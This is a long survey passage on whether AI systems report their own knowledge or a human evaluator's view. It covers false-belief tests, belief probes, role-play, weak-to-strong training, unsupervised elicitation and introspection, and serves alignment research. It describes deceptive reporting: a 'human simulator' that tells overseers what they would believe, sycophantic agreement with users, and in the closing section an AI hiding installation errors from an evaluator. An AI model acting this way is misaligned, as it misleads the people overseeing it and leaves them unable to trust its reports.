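Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator by the model of people inside it. That model should make the simulator easy to turn into a program that predicts people's behaviour in general, so trainers could penalise any reporter that can easily be converted this way. The counterexample is a simulator scrambled so that nobody can reuse its workings. It would be more complicated than a plain simulator, but it might still be simpler than an honest reporter.

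One prize-winning idea was to distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator by how their answers change between similar events. In one example, a robber tries to hide his theft of a diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera, and each attempt takes half as long as the last. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two video frames. The honest reporter's answer is "stolen" every time, while the human simulator's switches to "safe" on the tenth attempt. Trainers could penalise sudden changes like this, but they would need a measure of similarity between events. If they use the predictor's internal state, the method depends on how the predictor stores information. A predictor that stores it as sentences can go from a safe diamond to a stolen one by adding the word "not", and then the honest reporter's answer must also change suddenly.

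## Whether language models keep other people's beliefs apart from their own

A human simulator is easier to learn if the AI already has a model of people that its reporter can reuse. Large language models may have one, because they learn to predict the next word of human writing, much of which is about what somebody thinks, hides or is wrong about. But a system might predict such text well and still confuse what a person believes with what the system itself treats as true.

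### False-belief tests and small changes to them

Language models do very well on the test with Sally's marble. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found that both people and models scored at or near the maximum. Every model predicted that a character who had been out of the room would look for the object where he remembered seeing it. Five of the 51 people made a mistake on newly written stories, usually by giving a vague answer such as "he'll look in the room".

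A model, like a child, could pass the test by always naming the place where the marble started, without modeling Sally's beliefs. The story is so well known that models could easily pick up this shortcut. Researchers check for it by changing a detail. If the containers are transparent, Sally can see that her basket is empty and should look in the box. If the question is about Anne, who moved the marble, the answer is also the box. ChatGPT and other models have made mistakes after changes like these. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* notes that researchers assume the same changes make no difference to people.

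A mistake on an altered story doesn't show which part of the task went wrong. A model that overlooks the word "transparent" has misjudged what Sally can see, but it might still reason correctly from that error to what she believes.

A model may also have read the test and its answers during training. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) list this, missing information about the models, and inconsistent controls among the reasons the test has been unreliable for language models. They gave 192 versions of the test to 17 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) repeats an earlier comparison of people and models, using 41 open-weight models. Researchers can find out how many words some of these models learned from, which matters to anyone who thinks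 people learn to reason about false beliefs partly through language.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that newer "reasoning models" such as GPT-5, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, are harder to confuse. This may not mean they model minds better, since a system that reads the story more carefully would also make fewer mistakes.

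### Predicting an opponent

A model could answer questions about Sally correctly and still fail to use such answers when it has to act. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore had people and models play two games in which it helps to predict an opponent.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best to work when the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. The participant always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. Some models chose their own moves, while others predicted the employer's choice and the experimenters played the best reply to that prediction for them.

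| Model | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, did about as well as the 67 people who played. The others earned less than people did.

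Better predictions can't explain all of the gains in the table. Gemini earned over 50 per cent more when it predicted first, although its predictions about the employer were less accurate than a coin toss. Groups that changed their choice more often between rounds also earned more on average, perhaps because frequent changes make a player harder for an adaptive program to exploit. A high payoff in this game is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out what its opponent expects.

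The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the three moves renamed as letters because language models have favourite moves in the ordinary version. The opponents were programs that reasoned to different depths. One predicted the player's next move from earlier ones, and a more sophisticated one also allowed for the player trying to predict its moves. GPT-5 adjusted to how deeply its opponent reasoned and did better than the human players. But the humans had at most three seconds for each move, and some might have done better with more time.

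### Fact, belief and knowledge

Acknowledging a belief that someone has just stated seems much easier than predicting an opponent. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can distinguish fact, belief and knowledge in *Belief in the Machine*. Their benchmark, KaBLE, uses 1,000 statements, half true and half false, and puts each into several kinds of question.

A question about fact might be "Is it true that the sun goes round the earth?" The right answer is no. A question about belief might be "I believe that the sun goes round the earth. Do I believe that the sun goes round the earth?" The right answer is yes, and would be yes whatever the statement. Questions about knowledge differ from both, because a person can know only what is true.

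The full study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives average results for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
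| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely models were to acknowledge "I believe that ..." when the belief was false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy for "Mary believes that ..." | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models hardly ever lose track of Mary's false belief, so they must be able to handle the idea that someone believes something untrue. But when the user is the one who is wrong, they tend to correct him instead of acknowledging what he believes. The children who failed the test with Sally's marble made a similar mistake.

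Someone who says "I believe the sun goes round the earth. Do I believe that?" may sound as though he is asking whether he is right, which might explain wrong answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, and each model answered 18,000 questions, for which the right answer was always yes.

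With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap rose to 50 points for "I vaguely remember that ..." and 49 for "I am certain that ...". The gap reversed for "I seriously doubt that ...", with models acknowledging the user's doubt 69.1 per cent of the time when the statement was false and 54.4 per cent when it was true. Doubting a false statement is reasonable, so the models seem more likely to acknowledge an attitude that fits the facts.

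The user's stated confidence also affected the accuracy of the five largest models. When the user claimed to be between 0 and 80 per cent confident, these models were right at least 73 per cent of the time. At 100 per cent confidence, their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true ones hardly changed.

Nguyen and Salim then looked at the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In about 43 per cent of a sample, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, models answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time when they did this and 75.8 per cent when they reasoned in some other way. Some feature of the question might have caused both the checking and the mistake, so the researchers also added instructions that required, allowed or forbade checking. The table gives accuracy on false statements, averaged over the ten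 models.

| What the user says | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

A single instruction therefore prevents most of the errors, which suggests that the models can acknowledge a false belief but often answer a different question. Even when told not to check, they were wrong about one time in five, and more often when the wording was "vaguely remember".

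They also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the model's next step. All ten models gave false statements a larger share of their attention when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Reducing this attention in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. Its accuracy in judging the same false statements fell only from 83 to 80 per cent, so the gain did not come merely from answering yes more often. The other nine models showed little benefit or mixed effects.

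Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently, and they used single questions rather than conversations. They also point out that an instruction not to check facts could stop a model from correcting users who need correction.

### Reading a character's belief inside a model

Answers alone can't show whether a model stores a character's belief separately from the facts of the story. Researchers look for such a record with a **linear probe**, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, adds a constant, and turns the total, t, into a probability:

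probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose a model has read a story about the guard, and a probe for "he believes the diamond is there" reads two numbers from the model, 1.2 and 0.4. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −1, then t = 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the probability is about 0.73. Researchers adjust the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit a set of labelled stories. Real probes read many more numbers, but researchers keep them linear because a more powerful program might compute the guard's belief from any record of the story. A linear probe can do little more than detect what the model has already made easy to read.

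As in the false-belief task, the stories have to include mistakes, or a probe could read the facts instead of the guard's belief.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions that separates a character's beliefs from the model's own. In each video, two characters move around a simple map with three rooms. In one video of each pair, a character sees everything that matters and has a true belief, while in the other, a closed door leaves the character with a false one.

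The researchers probed two models that take video as well as text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Each layer of these models contains many attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the input, and the researchers used a separate probe for each head. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards could accurately tell whether a statement matched what the character believed, but probes on heads in the first layers could not. The numbers produced by one of the most informative heads formed four separate clusters, which distinguished between what was right from the character's point of view and what was right for someone who had seen everything.

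This shows that the model contains the information, but the model may never use it, just as the guard had both weights and never compared them. The probe might also be detecting something that only accompanies the belief. If a door is closed in every false-belief story and open in every true one, a probe that detects the door's position would give the same results as one that detects the belief.

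Changing the numbers gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took the heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted their output in the direction the probes had found. The model then did significantly better on the test questions without further training, so those heads can influence its answers. The model may not have been using them this way before, since the shift could have strengthened a signal that was too weak to matter.

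*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a model that draws the right conclusion about the other party in a negotiation but doesn't act on it. The model says that the other party wants firewood, then offers water. When the instructions tell it to consider the other party's state of mind, it makes a sensible offer.

The researchers used two copies of a model to find where it stores such conclusions. They gave the first copy a dialogue, put its internal numbers from one layer into the second copy, and asked the second copy what the speakers believed, wanted or intended. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B correctly identified one speaker's beliefs in each type of dialogue.

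| Source of the numbers | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.6% | 65.9% |
| Layer 0 | 24.1% | 60.2% |
| Layer 2 | 25.0% | 61.0% |
| Layer 10 | 11.5% | 42.6% |
| Layer 24 | 8.9% | 6.8% |

The researchers conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers. This seems to contradict the GridToM results, in which the first layers were uninformative. The models and tasks differ, but the two methods also measure different things. A second copy of a language model can do much more reasoning than a linear probe. At layer 0 the first copy has barely begun to process the dialogue, so its numbers may contain little more than the words, from which the second copy then works out the beliefs. If so, the second copy's high scores at layer 0 don't show that the first copy had represented anyone's belief.

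They then trained a small set of additional weights in the early layers so that the second copy would answer these questions better. This also improved the model's conversation in negotiation and persuasion, which suggests that the numbers in those layers affect what it says, whatever they represent.

### Whether the model has a view behind the role

A language model can also speak as a character. When it plays Charles Darwin, it will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that scientists of his time believed in and physicists now reject. An honest reporter would have to state the model's own view, so it matters whether the model still has one while it plays the part.

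In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether language models keep a character's beliefs apart from their own. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, using ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Then they checked whether playing a character moved the scores for that character's false beliefs towards 1.

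They put the model into character in several ways. The simplest was an instruction describing the character, and with it the model identified itself as the character every time. They also trained the model on 300 answers written in the character's voice. A deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's outlook and trains the model first to answer accordingly, then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful more generally.

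Two more tests measured how firmly the models held the false claims. In one, the researchers presented a claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Further training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
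|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained only on a character's answers spoke convincingly as that character, but its probe readings hardly changed and it usually backed down when challenged, so it does seem to have kept its own view behind the role. After Open Character Training, the model defended the character's false beliefs most of the time, although its probe readings had changed less than half as much as the misaligned model's. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its probe figure is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other figures cover a wider range of claims.

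The researchers had the model play characters such as Darwin, then compared false claims that each character would have believed with false claims on the same subjects that he would have rejected. The probe scored the first kind as less false, and this held for all 15 characters when the model role-played by following an instruction. So while the model plays Darwin, its internal numbers carry some information about which falsehoods Darwin accepted.

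These results depend on what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it might respond to something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their own data give a reason to take this seriously. After the model was trained on a character's answers, the character's false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the probe, only 0.05 higher than before training. They must therefore have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Claims that many people once believed may score as partly true because many people wrote them down. If so, the probe would be measuring human opinion as well as the model's view, which is the difficulty that Herrmann and Levinstein raised about judging probes by accuracy.

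### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for beliefs in a model's behaviour instead of its internal numbers. They suppose the model has a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, that, for example, a patient has kidney disease. If the model acts on such a belief, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of its answers and predict the rest.

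For a decision with two options, the chance of choosing the first is

logit(chance) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and a and b describe how the model turns its belief into that decision. If z is 0.7, a is 0 and b is 1, the chance is 0.7. If b is 5, it rises to nearly 0.99, so the model almost always acts once its belief is clearly above one half.

Researchers tested models in three settings: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, working out which player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each setting they used 500 cases and asked for 16 kinds of answer about each, including probabilities, decisions and bets at stated odds. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a good bet on it may seem to have no consistent belief.

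For the most capable models, a single hidden number, z, predicted the answers well. Given two cases, z correctly predicted which would get the higher answer about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement, and asking a capable model for a probability was a fairly good way to measure its belief.

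But a model can answer consistently from a belief that isn't its own. Suppose the vault's AI answers every question as the guard would. It says the diamond is there, gives theft a probability of 0.0001 and refuses to bet on a theft at any ordinary odds. That one probability predicts all of these answers, but it describes the guard's belief. A human simulator could therefore do perfectly on this test, and so could an honest reporter that puts theft at 0.98.

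Smolin and Wilder discuss the similar question of whether belief z belongs to the model in general, to the model in one conversation, or to a character it is playing. They let models reason about a case for a while, continued the reasoning several times from the same point, and compared the resulting beliefs. The models' beliefs changed considerably as they reasoned, so the same model can reach different views in different conversations.

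### Imitating people who know less

A model that imitates a less informed person has to keep its own knowledge out of its answers. Otherwise the curse of knowledge will make the imitation too accurate.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues, who have since revised it to use Claude Opus 5.5. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave them surveys, and had them play economic games for real money. They then had the model answer as each person would.

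Given only a person's age, gender, politics and similar details, the model matched 60.4 per cent of their answers to a long-running American social survey. Adding the interview and other survey answers raised this to 72.8 per cent. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched 79.5 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the extra information closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's first score and people's own consistency. The extra information also roughly halved several distortions, such as simulated people being too similar to each other.

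In the games, however, simulated people made choices closer to the earnings-maximising one than real people did. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to share some money with another, and the earnings-maximising choice is to give nothing. The interviews and surveys did not reduce this "hyper-rationality", and neither did training another model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers.

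This resembles excess accuracy, but a person who shares money may be generous rather than mistaken. A model may fail to imitate him because it gets his values wrong, without attributing to him any knowledge he lacks. The games therefore can't show whether a model playing the guard would reveal that the diamond is a fake.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, deal with missing knowledge more directly by simulating people who are learning from an AI assistant. For each concept in a topic, their program records whether the simulated learner is unaware of it, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well. A language model writes the learner's messages under rules based on this record. The learner can't bring up concepts he is unaware of and makes mistakes with those he struggles with.

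The record changes as the assistant explains concepts. A good explanation moves a concept up one level, while a mention can only make the learner aware of it. The learner can't fully understand a concept before he understands the ones it depends on, and too much new material at once slows him down. He never forgets anything during a session.

The external record keeps track of what the model might not track by itself. If the observer at the vault has never thought of camera weakness number 9, the record marks him as unaware of it, and the rules forbid the model to mention it on his behalf.

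Lee and colleagues compared their simulated learners with 705 sessions in which real people talked to an assistant about mathematics or a professional subject. They checked whether the simulation and the real sessions gave the same result for which of two assistants, or two ways of explaining, worked better. Where the real sessions showed a clear enough difference, the results matched 73 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The simulation did better than three simulators that did not update a record of what the learner knew, and its results matched best for people who began as novices.

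A simulation can rank teachers correctly even if its learners are a little too clever, as long as this is true with every teacher. Testing whether the model's own knowledge still affects the simulated learner's messages would require giving simulated and real novices the same problems and comparing their mistakes.

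## Whose view trained models report, and what a model of the evaluator can correct

A model trained on human answers can learn either the subject or the labeller's view of it, including the labeller's errors. Since 2023, researchers have tested which of these language models learn, often by deliberately adding errors to the training answers.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and wrongly when "Bob" did. Bob's errors follow rules. In addition problems, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 45 = 78. The researchers made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

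They then trained linear probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, since these are the same until the probe is tested on Bob's questions. Probes on the middle layers usually kept giving the right answer while the model gave Bob's answer, but some probes on later layers matched the model's output instead.

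The researchers measured this by how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. They trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the right answers to Alice's questions. It therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89 per cent.

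They also trained an anomaly detector only on the probes' readings from Alice's easy questions, so that it learned what normal readings look like and could flag unusual ones. Given one hard question of Alice's and one of Bob's, the best detectors rated Bob's as more unusual about 95 per cent of the time. A detector like this could warn an owner not to trust an answer, but it would not supply a better one.

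These models needed the truth to answer for Alice, so their training encouraged them to keep it in a readable form. Some of the prompts are also worded "Does Bob think that ...?", and a model that answers those with Bob's error is reporting his view correctly. The experiments show that a model can hold both the true answer and Bob's at once, but a model trained only on Bob's answers might not.

Later studies used less artificial characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B as the model played 15 characters. The probe did worst on a British wizard and a citizen of the Federation, though it still scored about 0.9 out of 1 on both. On all three models in the study, the lowest score was for a fictional character. One explanation the paper offers is that such characters live in internally consistent worlds. If so, the probe may partly detect what is true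 in the story.

The paper also tests whether detectors confuse lying with disobedience. A model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in round brackets. One answer is 13 in square brackets, which is true but breaks the rule, and the other is 11 in round brackets, which is false but follows it. A detector that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the true answer as the lie.

Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical characters is more encouraging. They report that the direction separating the falsehoods a character accepted from those he rejected is almost at right angles to the direction for truth, so a probe can read one without much interference from the other. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes aiming probes at whatever the model uses to represent the persona it is playing, in the hope that they will generalize better to new situations, and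 notes that truthfulness probes are not yet robust.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In the quirky models, the name in the question tells the model whose answer to give. Labels from a fallible person carry no such signal. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case with a small AI as the fallible labeller. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

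share of gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

Suppose the labeller gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 75 per cent, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 90 per cent. The student has then recovered half the gap between the labeller and the copy. A student that imitated the labeller perfectly would also get 60 per cent, and so would recover none of the gap.

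| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak labellers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest labellers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
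| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | Practice on similar text without labels |

The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own answer when that answer differs from the label. It raised the share on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when the gap between the models was largest.

The students did copy some of the labeller's mistakes. With ordinary training, they agreed with the labeller more often than the labeller was right. If a labeller is right on 70 questions in 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of those agreements must be on wrong answers. When the gap between student and labeller was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding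 that moment requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate the labeller perfectly.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains such corrections by assuming that the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, in which the student has more capacity than the teacher, trains under tighter constraints, or stops training early. It then studies a simple case with none of these advantages, so why students correct their teachers' mistakes is still an open question.

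*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that the most accurate teacher is not always the best one, because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one guard presses the wrong key 5 times in 100, and another is fooled by all camera tricks, which occur 2 times in 100. The second guard is more accurate, but that guard's errors may do more harm because the AI can represent "what fools the guard".

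Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make imitation look easier to avoid than it will be. Their strong models may not have learned much that would help them imitate a weak model, but future systems will probably have detailed models of people. The strong models were also trained on a lot of competent human writing about similar questions, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out.

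*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak teachers still tend to do worse than models trained on correct answers, and that wrong labels do much more damage when the new cases differ from the training cases. The paper treats the task as learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. That approach helps only if something other than the labels shows which ones are wrong.

### Searching for the truth without labels

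Researchers could avoid the labeller's errors by not using labels at all. Collin Burns had earlier proposed such a method with other co-authors, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Is the diamond there?" and makes two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". A probe reads the model's internal numbers for each version and gives the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the statement is true. Training minimises

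loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and his co-authors hoped that few features inside a model other than its knowledge would behave this way.

After the swap, a probe that reads the truth gives p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, and one that reads the guard's belief gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0. Both have a loss of 0, as does a probe that answers yes whenever the question has an even number of letters. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe with zero loss exists for any way of sorting questions into two groups. The theorem doesn't establish which probe training will find, so they ran experiments.

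They asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, the unsupervised methods often sorted the reviews by that word, and their accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

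In a subtler version, nobody stated an opinion. The model had to name the topic of a text, and the examples it was given showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

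Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not track Alice's beliefs. When her opinion is in the text, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" appears twice. But they expect better methods to encounter beliefs like Alice's, because any consistency rule that a model's knowledge satisfies will also fit a person's coherent beliefs. They also doubt that a model contains few enough such sets of beliefs for people to list them and pick out the model's own, because the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text.

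A newer method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests it on a task where pretrained models far outperform people. Human labellers were right on only 60 per cent of the test questions, and prompting a model with their labels failed to bring out its full ability. The paper also describes a task designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

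Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on harder data, including probes trained on easy labelled questions. When asked to judge whether political statements were correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Some methods also do worse when nearly all of the training examples have the same answer, which would be a problem for the vault, where most nights pass without a theft. Another test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objective answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the claims. They found no method that worked reliably under any of these conditions. Combining several probes, or mixing methods with and without labels, helped only partly.

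### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a paper from August 2026, keeps the flawed labels but tells the model about their flaws by including a description of the evaluator in each training example. In use, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. The hope is that it has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and will answer as the better one would want.

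In one experiment on political bias, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers written from four viewpoints: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. Each answer carried a label describing its viewpoint. The researchers then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which was not in the training data, on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of a topic.

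The other experiment concerned flattery. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5 7B has to say whether it is correct. The evaluator has a suggestibility, s, which determines the reward:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the label showed as 33 to 100 per cent. In the main test, the label was 0 per cent.

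The researchers compared the method with training without labels and with training on randomly shuffled labels, which controls for the extra text. The figures are averages over five training runs for the political experiment and nine for the sums.

| Measure | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
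| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Half of the users' sums were wrong. The second row is consistent with the third only if it counts all the problems. A model that always agreed would then score 50 per cent, so the original model agreed with nearly every wrong sum.

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and changing the label affected the models' responses as the researchers had hoped. But the political model recovered less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. Its test label also describes presenting all sides with equal rigour, so it may have worked as an ordinary instruction. The model trained on shuffled labels may have learned to ignore such text. The grader was an AI from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, so the researchers treat the figures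 as a rough guide.

In the flattery test, six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, and three stayed as flattering as before. The test is also easier than it first appears, because whenever s is below 1, the model earns more reward by correcting a wrong sum than by agreeing with it. This was true for labels from 33 to 67 per cent, about half of the training examples, so the model had already learned that honesty earns more reward with strict evaluators and only had to extend this to stricter ones. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at s = 0.25, a level they had left out of training, which they could do because they knew the correct sums.

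For the vault, the description might be "an evaluator who knows everything that happened last night". Given this description, even an evaluation simulator would tell the truth, but no training example comes from such an evaluator. The researchers acknowledge that a model might use the description to guess which real evaluator is judging it, and answer as that person would. They expect it to take the description at face value to some extent, but are uncertain. They also accept that people may describe their own failings wrongly, though they think accurate descriptions are easier to give than accurate feedback.

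### Asking the model about itself

The owner could also ask the AI whether it is giving its own view or his. Its answer would be informative only if it depended on what was happening inside the AI. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments so far don't establish such dependence. They require a model's report to depend on its internal state in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. They also require the model to represent something about that state, such as "I was guessing", and not merely be affected by it.

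In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal numbers, showed the model some examples, and asked it to place new ones. The model did well, but the sentences described right and wrong actions, and the groups largely followed that difference, which is visible in the text. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups using randomly shuffled labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group. In another version of the experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model.

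In another experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added numbers representing a concept to the internal state of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". They sometimes did, even though nothing in the input hinted at the injection. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its internal state. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often still reported an injected thought. When the models were given a third option, interference through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly reported no interference. The models may therefore notice only that something is unusual.

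Other results are harder to explain without introspection. Binder and colleagues trained models that predicted their own behaviour better than another model with the same information could. Singh and colleagues accept that these predictions may draw on internal state, but argue that a model could make them by running its usual computation, without representing anything about itself. They conclude only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

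An AI can report honestly about the diamond without introspection in this strong sense. A person can answer "do I believe it's raining?" by looking out of the window, and an AI can likewise answer a question about the vault from what it has worked out about the vault. The evidence matters more if the owner relies on the AI to tell him which kind of reporter it is. If people graded the AI's earlier statements about itself, it may say whatever they would find convincing.

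### Working out what a rating means

A human simulator uses its model of the evaluator to predict his answers. A learner could use the same model to interpret them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI did. It describes the evaluator by a belief function, B(s | o), the probability he gives to the course of events s after observing o. In its worked examples, he considers only events that would have produced what he saw, as the careful person in Christiano's formula does. If he rates what he thinks happened, then

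rating(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) × value(s)

In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The AI can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean success or a hidden failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks 1 in 5 empty logs (an invented figure) comes from a failed installation.

| What happened | What he sees | His rating |
|---|---|---|
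| The installation works | Empty log | 8 |
| It fails and the AI hides the error | Empty log | 8 |
| It fails and the error shows | Error message | 0 |

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer that he values a hidden failure at 8 and a visible one at 0, and an AI trained on those values will hide its errors.

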